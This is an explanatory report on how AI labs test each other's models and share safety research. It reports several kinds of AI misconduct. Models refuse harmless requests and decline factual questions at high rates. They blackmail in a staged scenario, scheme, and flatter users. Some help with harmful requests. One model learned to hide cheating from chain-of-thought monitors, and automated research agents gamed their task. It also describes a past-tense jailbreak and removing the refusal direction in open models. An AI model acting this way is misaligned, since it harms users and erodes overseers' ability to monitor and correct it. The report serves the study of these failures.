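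Anthropic relied more on AI to do the testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing agent, a version of Claude that played a user in unusual situations. It produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude then scored them, usually blind to which model was being tested. Anthropic also tested whether models would blackmail someone in a fictional company and whether they could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

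### What the tests found

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer factual questions | Up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini declined far less often |
| Hallucination | Few false answers, because they gave few answers | o3 gave more correct answers and more false ones |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally strong, with a weakness for questions put in the past tense | o3 and o4-mini generally strong, GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 clearly weaker |
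| Refusing harmless requests | Sonnet 4 in under 1% of conversations | o3 in about 4% |
| Sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users too readily | Both had some trouble, and Opus 4 often went to extremes | Only o3 largely avoided it, and GPT‑4.1 often went to extremes |

The hallucination results show why a single number can mislead. On short factual questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 81% and Opus 4 refused 62%. When they did answer, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it hallucinated more. Whether o3 or Claude did better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Both sets of models answer such questions very well when they can look things up, which is how most people would use them.

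The table contains two kinds of refusal. OpenAI measured how often Claude declined to answer because it was unsure of a fact, while Anthropic measured how often models declined harmless work, such as routine security engineering, as if it were dangerous. Each lab's test made the other's reasoning models look overcautious. That may be a coincidence, but labs presumably write more tests for the faults they have worked hardest to remove.

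OpenAI's staff read through many of the errors their automatic grader made on jailbreak tests and concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent difference between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one test, a user posing as a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families, old people and disabled tenants. Sonnet 4 flatly refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants by lawful criteria, which was at least as safe, but the grader marked it as a failure.

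Grader errors can make one model look more than twice as dangerous as another that is equally safe. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 2% of the time and the grader catches every harmful answer. If it also wrongly fails 1% of the first model's safe answers and 5% of the second's, the measured failure rates will be about 3% and 7%.

Anthropic's most worrying finding was that GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including ones about drugs, bombs and attacks on sporting events, when an accompanying instruction encouraged them to be permissive. A direct request was usually enough. In a milder case, GPT‑4.1 proposed risky investments that would have roughly tripled the fees paid by a 68-year-old widow who had said she feared volatility. Opus 4 did some of the same things, but only after more persuasion.

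The staged scenarios produced less clear-cut results. In a modified version of the blackmail test, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Bowman and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with those of models that took the original version. In OpenAI's scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and the companies' models hardly differed overall. Opus 4 schemed more with its reasoning switched on than off. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly in its chain of thought, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words that suggested deception, which could make it harder to monitor.

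Anthropic found o3 as good as or better than its own models overall, and VentureBeat reported that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4. But o3 had no advantage over the Claude models when Anthropic ran a second, more independent auditing agent. The ranking depends on which of Anthropic's tools is used, so it is not very firm.

### What the two labs learned

Both companies called the exercise worthwhile, but most of what they reported learning confirmed what they already thought. OpenAI took Anthropic's results as support for its view that reasoning makes models safer, and said the problems with sycophancy and misuse matched its existing priorities. It found some of Anthropic's more unusual tests useful, such as those for the quasi-spiritual language Claude sometimes produces in very long conversations. Anthropic said it had learned about weaknesses in its own models and improved its tools.

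The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. OpenAI had launched GPT‑5 in early August, and Anthropic had already tested Claude Opus 4.1, which it said was much better on misuse. The labs gave up little by testing public models, because each was already selling its models to anyone. But this also limited what they could gain, since finding a fault before release is much more useful than finding it months later.

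Both labs were frank about the limits of the exercise. They had wanted to know what kinds of bad behaviour were possible and did not try to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. The main problems were these:

- Each lab knew its own models far better than the other's, and much of the material had been designed to trip up its own models. OpenAI built nearly all its scheming tests against its smaller reasoning models, for instance.
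- Anthropic's harness did not suit OpenAI's models, and it could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, at all.
- Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out any test that needed it.
- Anthropic ran its main behavioural tests on Claude with extended reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI usually left it on. The two reports therefore partly describe different versions of the same models.

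The labs also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This was sensible because a lab is well placed to spot errors in tests of its own models. The exchange also gave each company a chance to object to embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell what changed as a result.

Neither report announced a second round. OpenAI wrote that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. Anthropic thinks publishing test materials will reach more developers for less effort. It is probably right about the effort, but published tests become less useful as models train on them, and they can't show how a rival's model behaves with its filters off.

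### Access that a rival can withdraw

Cross-lab testing also depends on a competitor's goodwill. On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT‑5, breaching terms of service that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

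Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a company that hosts a model sees only the requests, and a set of hard coding problems could be a safety test or a way to find out what the next product has to beat. The two labs published their joint results less than four weeks after the dispute became public, so the dispute evidently did not end their cooperation. But a lab that relies on a rival for safety testing would be wise to get the terms in writing, including how much notice it will receive before access ends.

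### When labs share a contractor

Labs can also share evaluation work without an agreement, because they hire the same specialists. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security firm that tests models' hacking skills. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had cited its work in their evaluations. In 2026 Meta and Google each disclosed intrusions during tests run with the firm.

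Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, and blamed misconfigured evaluations. The disclosure does not establish whether Irregular or Anthropic's staff configured them, so it would be unsafe to count those breaches as a third case.

When several labs use one contractor, a single mistake can affect all of them. If the contractor's practice network is accidentally connected to the internet, every client's model could escape through it. A mistake in a test could do harm that is harder to notice. If a fault makes the practice servers impossible to break into, several labs will conclude at once that their models are poor hackers, and each may take the others' results as confirmation.

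A shared contractor does have the advantage of seeing more tests. Suppose a flaw lets the model escape in one run out of every 1,000. A lab that does 500 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one escape, while a contractor with four such clients has about an 86% chance across its 2,000 runs. The other three labs benefit only if the contractor checks every client's records and is free to warn them. Confidentiality clauses could easily prevent this, so labs should let their contractors describe any fault in the test environment to other clients without naming the lab where it was found. The labs would lose little by this, since the fault is in the contractor's work and reveals nothing about how they built their models.

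### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Some of the gaps in the 2025 exercise would close if the testers worked inside the lab. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with much the same access as a member of staff. In September 2026 Amodei called for frontier labs to accept such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match the commitment. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei proposed in a second essay on 30 November that the law require "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, along with government-approved testing and audits that could block an unsafe model.

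An embedded evaluator could examine a model before release, read its private reasoning and compare what staff say internally with what the company tells the public. A rival could never have this access. An organisation with evaluators in several labs could also pass general warnings between them, as a shared security team could, but its staff might need long restrictions on working for a competitor.

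Labs may share less with evaluators who can be forced to testify. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the agency also plans to demand testimony from METR, the non-profit that examined several of the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The agency has good reason to want METR's evidence, but a lab that expects its evaluator to testify has a reason to show it less, just as the risk of a lawsuit discourages candid incident reports.

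Government testers are the main alternative. OpenAI says that tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute led to concrete improvements in its systems. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, and Arvind Raman replaced him (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). Some people planning the labs' new standards body doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

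### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the new body came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called on the United States to set up an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for expert staff and the computing power for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy.

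Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plan to set up a safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They held several working-group meetings from July onwards, according to *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to start the body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

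The companies had first wanted a federal role. A draft White House order would have provided one, but it failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

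The authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what labs must do to honour the safety promises they have already made;
- certifying outside auditors.

The comparison with FINRA is useful mainly for showing what the plan lacks. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, but nearly every American broker that deals with the public has to belong. It can fine members and expel them from the industry, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The labs' authority would also have industry funding but no government supervisor. Nobody has set out what powers it would have over a member that broke the rules, so a lab that failed a test could presumably leave.

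The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add tests to those that CAISI already runs, but it was unclear how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. There is a decent case for in-house testing, which would give the authority its own evidence and spare developers from repeating similar tests for several bodies. But a body that writes the standard, runs the test and is funded by the firms it tests has few reasons to fail them. Certifying several competing auditors would be a little safer, provided the auditors do not win business by being lenient.

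Membership was also open. The working group did not expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, although they could come under the standards if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need testing. Leaving Meta out at first would be a serious gap because it competes directly with the three founders.

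By late September the group was discussing people for the top posts. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were candidates for scientific adviser. Both know the subject very well, but METR might one day need the authority's certification, and Christiano's two roles would tie the authority to a company it judges and to the agency whose work it may duplicate.

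The authority was therefore still a plan when these accounts appeared, and it had no chief executive, membership or settled powers. Reports of an October launch put it earlier than the founders' timetable does. Unless one of the three companies confirms them, these reports are weak evidence that the authority is operating.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On 29 September, while the labs were planning their own body, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The companies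 also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord is voluntary, and The National Law Review points out that it has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, what an auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, then tell the public that it passed.

A second set of promises followed in November, when six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. They also promised to disclose what their frontier models can do and to follow common technical standards.

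| | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Those three, plus Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere |
| Notable absences | Meta, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Google, Meta |
| Outside testing | Supports it and certifies auditors | Each company works with an auditor or evaluator | Companies allow some |
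| Penalty for breaking the rules | Not decided | None | Unclear |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three columns of the table. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris call, and none of the arrangements includes DeepSeek. Three overlapping sets of promises could also produce three slightly different definitions of an adequate test. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts, is trying to prevent this by turning international standards into practical criteria that assessors in different countries can use. If it works, a lab could show the same evidence to several authorities, which would save money and make it harder to seek out a lenient authority.

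Labs have also signed up to looser principles. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles for AI, which include shared responsibility among developers and deployers for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so they offer little guidance on how labs should test models.

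### Who writes the rules

Smaller developers worry that the biggest labs will design standards that suit themselves. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would draft them, who would have a say and whom they would benefit. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his claim that he does not object to common rules in principle.

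AI Central argues that the White House Accord demands almost nothing new of the signatories that run frontier labs, because they all already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Smaller firms would have to build all this from scratch if Congress turned the accord into law, as the text suggests it might. The worry is reasonable, because the cost of an audit does not shrink with the size of the company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn enough to cover a $5 million annual audit programme in about 40 minutes, but the same programme would use up 5% of the revenue of a firm that makes $100 million a year.

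The founders of the Standards Authority answer that they wanted a government framework and are going ahead alone because Washington did not provide one. Altman has said that he would welcome consistent federal requirements, but that the leading labs must set up a standards body even without government support. The founders also plan to cover only models above a certain level of capability, which should exempt most small companies. Hassabis would add that serious testing is expensive and that industry is the most likely source of funding.

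The first answer is fairly convincing about motive, since companies that only wanted to keep rivals out would hardly have asked for a federal supervisor. It does not address the effect, because a standard can keep newcomers out even if that was not the intent. The answer about capability depends on who sets the threshold. Under the current plan, the founders' own body would set it and could lower it as competitors caught up.

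The objection applies much more to rules about who may certify auditors or which models need a test before release than to shared tools and reporting formats. A small developer can use Inspect for free, and it loses nothing if Google and Anthropic report their results in the same format. The founders could give developers such as Cohere seats on the committee that sets the testing threshold, and publish the reasons for every change to the threshold. They could also pay for the tests of firms below a certain size, which would cost little compared with testing their own models.

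## Safety and interpretability research

Cross-lab tests can show that a model flatters or lies to its users, but they rarely show why or how to stop it. Safety researchers try to answer those questions, and a fix that works on one lab's models may well work on another's. But the labs know little about each other's progress. In November 2026, when an interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices, he said he didn't know whether its approach was safe and that "I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

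### What safety research produces

Safety researchers produce at least six kinds of output. Some are short enough to email, while others are useless without the model they came from.

| Output | Example | What else a rival could do with it | How well it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding about a failure | A model answers forbidden questions if they are in the past tense | Use it to win customers from the lab that admitted it | Very well |
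| Training method | Training a model on people's choices between answers | Make its own product more useful | Well, if the description is complete |
| Software | A program that simulates difficult users | Adapt it to improve general ability | Very well |
| Dataset | Thousands of pairs of answers, with the better one marked | Train a better chatbot | Well, once the lab removes private data |
| Deliberately flawed model | A model that researchers trained to have a secret goal | Learn how to plant such a goal | Well only if it started as an open model |
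| Tool trained on one model | A decoder for that model's internal activity | Learn about the model's structure | Badly, because it needs that model's weights |

Findings about model failures are easy to share and often the most useful. A lab that learns that a rival's model fakes its test results can look for the same behaviour in its own model the same day. Software is nearly as easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that general tools for safety research could also speed up work on capabilities, but they think the added risk may be minimal because so much other software already exists.

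Researchers build deliberately flawed models to test whether their methods can find a known fault. A lab that shared a flawed version of its best model would give away most of what makes that model valuable, so rival labs have to build the flawed models they share from models that anyone can download.

### How a safety technique became a product

A capability externality is a gain in a model's general ability that comes as a by-product of safety work. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

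1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A separate "reward model" learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is about e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time.
4. Training adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

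Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for modern AI systems came out of a collaboration between rivals. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to define one. This mattered for safety because people often can't state exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly stated goal can do harm.

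By 2022 RLHF had obvious commercial value. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT‑3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training taught models to refuse some dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions and answer questions, which is what customers pay for. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research training programme, treats RLHF as a grey area because the profits it helped bring in also paid for more capabilities work. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 project, argued in 2023 that RLHF sped up AI less than critics claimed, partly because training a model on good example answers works nearly as well. He is judging his own invention, but his point is reasonable, because chatbots would probably have become popular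 even with somewhat cruder training.

In the contribution rule, a capability externality raises d, the competitive loss from helping a rival. In 2017, d was close to zero because neither lab had a chatbot to sell. A lab that made a similar discovery today would have a strong reason to keep it private, even if sharing it would make other labs' models much safer.

Audits for hidden objectives have a much smaller externality. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages.

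A rival that reads about this experiment learns how to search for a secret goal, which does very little to improve a model's maths or coding. It might help engineers a little in finding other faults in their training data. The failed team's experience matters more for pooling. Labs can share the audit method freely, but a lab can't use the strongest version on a rival's model without access that the rival would almost certainly refuse.

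### Whether safety and capability work can be separated

Some researchers doubt that anyone can separate safety research from capability research, because almost any insight into how models work could help someone build a stronger one, and it is hard to predict which insights will. They would share sensitive ideas only within a network of people who promise not to use them for capability work. Others think that published safety research helps safety more than capabilities, and that a lack of ideas is not the main thing holding back the top labs' capability teams.

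Much of this dispute is about how large a technique's capability externalities are relative to its safety benefit. Suppose a lab will be able to build a dangerous model in 18 months but needs 24 months to learn how to make it safe, so it is 6 months short. A technique that saves 5 months of safety work and brings the dangerous model forward by 2 reduces the shortfall to 3 months. A technique that saves 2 months and brings the model forward by 5 increases it to 9.

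Researchers can rarely predict accurately how much safety work will also advance capabilities. The two are especially hard to separate in work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. A coding model that stops faking its test results is safer, and it also sells better. Labs may therefore say that a technique is too dangerous to publish when they mainly want to keep the benefit for themselves. One rough check is whether the lab uses the technique in its own products, which would show that concern about advancing capabilities has not stopped it from advancing its own.

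### Why interpretability is a special case

A lab can publish an interpretability method in full and still prevent rivals from using it on the lab's own models. The method requires researchers to record what happens inside a model as it runs, and only someone with the weights can do that.

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder. A model represents ideas as patterns across thousands of numbers, and each number takes part in many patterns, so the numbers are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite them as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature and may find, for example, that it responds to flattery. They then force the feature on or off to check whether the model's answers change as expected.

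In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 interpretability tools for Gemma 2, a family of open models. Few universities could have afforded to build them, because the work took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. DeepMind released a second set, for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025.

Anthropic's circuit tracing follows how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. In March 2025 its researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

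Two months later Anthropic released circuit-tracing software for open models but kept private the tools it had trained on Claude. That August its researchers joined others from Google DeepMind and several smaller organisations to review what researchers had learned by using the approach on open models. None of the labs had to reveal its best model to take part.

Interpretability findings can be dangerous when a model's weights are public. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many open chat models depend on a single direction in their internal activity to refuse requests. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove that direction, and the model will then answer most harmful questions. The finding is much less useful to someone attacking a closed model, because they can't access its internals.

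It is unclear how well findings on open models carry over to closed ones. The best evidence concerns training methods rather than interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) developed fixes on models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but frontier models are probably much larger still, have had far more reinforcement learning, and may have faults that small models aren't capable enough to show.

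A lab should trust a shared method more than a shared conclusion, because it can test the method on its own model within days. It can use a claim about where one open model stores a particular idea only as a guide to what to look for.

Outside specialists can take the methods into closed labs. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, but it will also publish them.

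The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. An evaluator with this kind of access at several labs could check whether the same warning signs appear inside GPT and Claude.

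### An agreement about chains of thought

Labs can also make the same training choice without exchanging recipes. One example is monitoring, in which a second model reads a reasoning model's chain of thought and flags any plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) recommended that labs invest in this kind of monitoring. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its many co-authors.

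The 2025 paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" accepts that monitors will miss some misbehaviour. It also warns that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning might be fragile, because training can teach a model to hide its intentions. A few months earlier, OpenAI researchers had penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. In many cases the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

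An invented example shows why a lab might prefer not to penalise a model's bad reasoning. Suppose the model cheats in 100 test runs and a monitor catches 90 of them by reading its reasoning. If the lab penalises bad reasoning, cheating might fall to 60 runs, but the monitor might catch only 10, so undetected cases would rise from 10 to 50.

The graders that assign rewards during training should see a model's answers and actions but not its chain of thought. OpenAI has said it follows this practice. Any lab could promise to do the same without describing its data, its rewards or the scale of its training, and an auditor with access to the training code could check. A lab that keeps the promise benefits even when its rivals do not, because it can still monitor its own models, so free riding is much less of a problem here than in a pool of research.

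Such a promise has drawbacks. Unpolished reasoning may embarrass the lab, and competitors could use it for distillation, so labs have reasons to hide the full text from customers. Hiding it also keeps it from outside researchers, including the rival lab in the 2025 cross-lab tests.

A promise about graders may also not be enough. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's new flagship model, Astra, reasoned less in visible text. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that some advanced systems conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, but this claim is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources.

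OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, investigates what makes a model's chain of thought easier or harder to monitor. The researchers could not always measure monitorability directly, so they used two stand-ins: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes in its chain of thought.

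Models with lower perplexity or certain architectural changes reasoned better without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4. If it always gives 50%, its perplexity is 2. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. Labs spend heavily to lower perplexity because models that predict text better are usually more capable.

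Pachocki has since proposed that labs agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

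Labs would find a perplexity limit much harder to accept than a promise to hide chains of thought from graders, which is a small concession. The limit would stop them from making better base models, and competitors who agreed to it would face the antitrust problems that come with any joint limit on output.

Perplexity measurements are easier to share, because a lab can report a model's perplexity without explaining how it achieved that score. thezvi reports that OpenAI has released figures for its own models over time. To compare results, rivals would need to test their models on the same unpublished text and correct for differences in how the models split words into pieces. Sharing the results would still reveal roughly how far ahead or behind each lab was.

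### How much stays unpublished

Nobody outside the labs knows how much safety research they keep to themselves. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies do a significant fraction of the work on alignment tests internally and publish it after long delays or not at all. Most other evidence is individual accounts, many of them collected in *On closed-door AI safety research*.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than on existential risk. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said colleagues had pushed back on several of his projects that drew attention to existential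 risk.

Google DeepMind introduced formal restrictions on publication. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. According to the essay's summary of the same report, the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, so it may not have affected most safety work. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

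Anthropic seems more open. Two of its researchers told the essay's author, in conversations about two years apart, that the company generally favoured publishing safety work but did not publish everything. Teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. These accounts come from the company's own staff, but they fit with the large amount that Anthropic publishes.

The essay attributes most unpublished work to ordinary causes such as lack of time. A private channel between labs would address some reasons for withholding research but not others.

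| Why a lab withholds research | What would get it shared |
|---|---|
| Staff have no time to write a full paper | Short notes with a lower standard of polish |
| It would help attackers or advance capabilities | A private exchange, or a summary without the dangerous details |
| Future models might train on it and copy the behaviour it describes | A private exchange |
| It reveals a problem that nobody can fix yet | A private exchange, or an auditor who can describe the problem without naming the lab |
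| It would show that the lab is not using an expensive safeguard | An outside audit |
| It helps the lab to sell itself as the safest | A legal duty or a financial reward |

Competitive advantage may become a more common reason for labs to withhold safety research. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found that they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. Customers can't buy a self-driving car that regulators consider unsafe, so a company that solves a safety problem first may reach the market first. If governments begin to block unsafe AI models, frontier labs could have a similar reason to keep their solutions to themselves.

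### Private sharing or open publication

One advantage of private sharing is that a company's lawyers and press officers will probably approve sharing an alarming result more readily if only a few rival safety teams can read it.

The Frontier Model Forum already offers a private channel. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the Forum's published terms do not appear to cover ways of fixing problems, such as new training methods, though the safety protocols that the Forum says its members have exchanged may include some.

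Knowledge also spreads without any agreement. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in the essay, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This probably helps labs whose employees live in the same city and attend the same parties, but does little for a university in another country.

Outside researchers lose the most from private sharing. They have to guess what the labs already know, so they may spend a year repeating work that a lab has already finished. They may also avoid an important topic because they wrongly assume that someone inside is working on it. Smaller developers lose access to fixes. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because a result that only a few competitors have seen gets far less scrutiny than one that hundreds of academics have tried to reproduce.

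The essay raises two possible benefits of secrecy. Labs that can't copy each other's safety work must hire their own experts, who may understand the work better and apply it more carefully. This also leaves them fewer people and chips for building more powerful models. These are weak reasons to withhold a fix, because a lab that won't pay for a safety team is just as likely to release its unsafe model anyway.

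A sensible default would be to publish safety research openly, but share it privately first when there is a specific danger. Labs could borrow the 90-day convention that security researchers use for software flaws. A lab would send a fix to its rivals at once and publish it after 90 days, unless an independent reviewer agreed that publication would do harm. This would give labs time to protect their models without permanently shutting out everyone else.

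### Automated safety research

AI systems have begun to do some of this research themselves, which could change what is worth pooling. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas, and asked them to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the copies recovered 97% of the performance gap but also found ways to game the task.

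In August 2026, Chen and colleagues ran a larger study in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

1. Four agents read the existing research and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five research agents each proposed a fix and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code. It rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
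4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a shared forum, and the agents started again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and 100% that it closed. If the untrained model scored 40% and the trained one scored 70%, the method closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 50% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. Because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents could not succeed by mastering one easy test.

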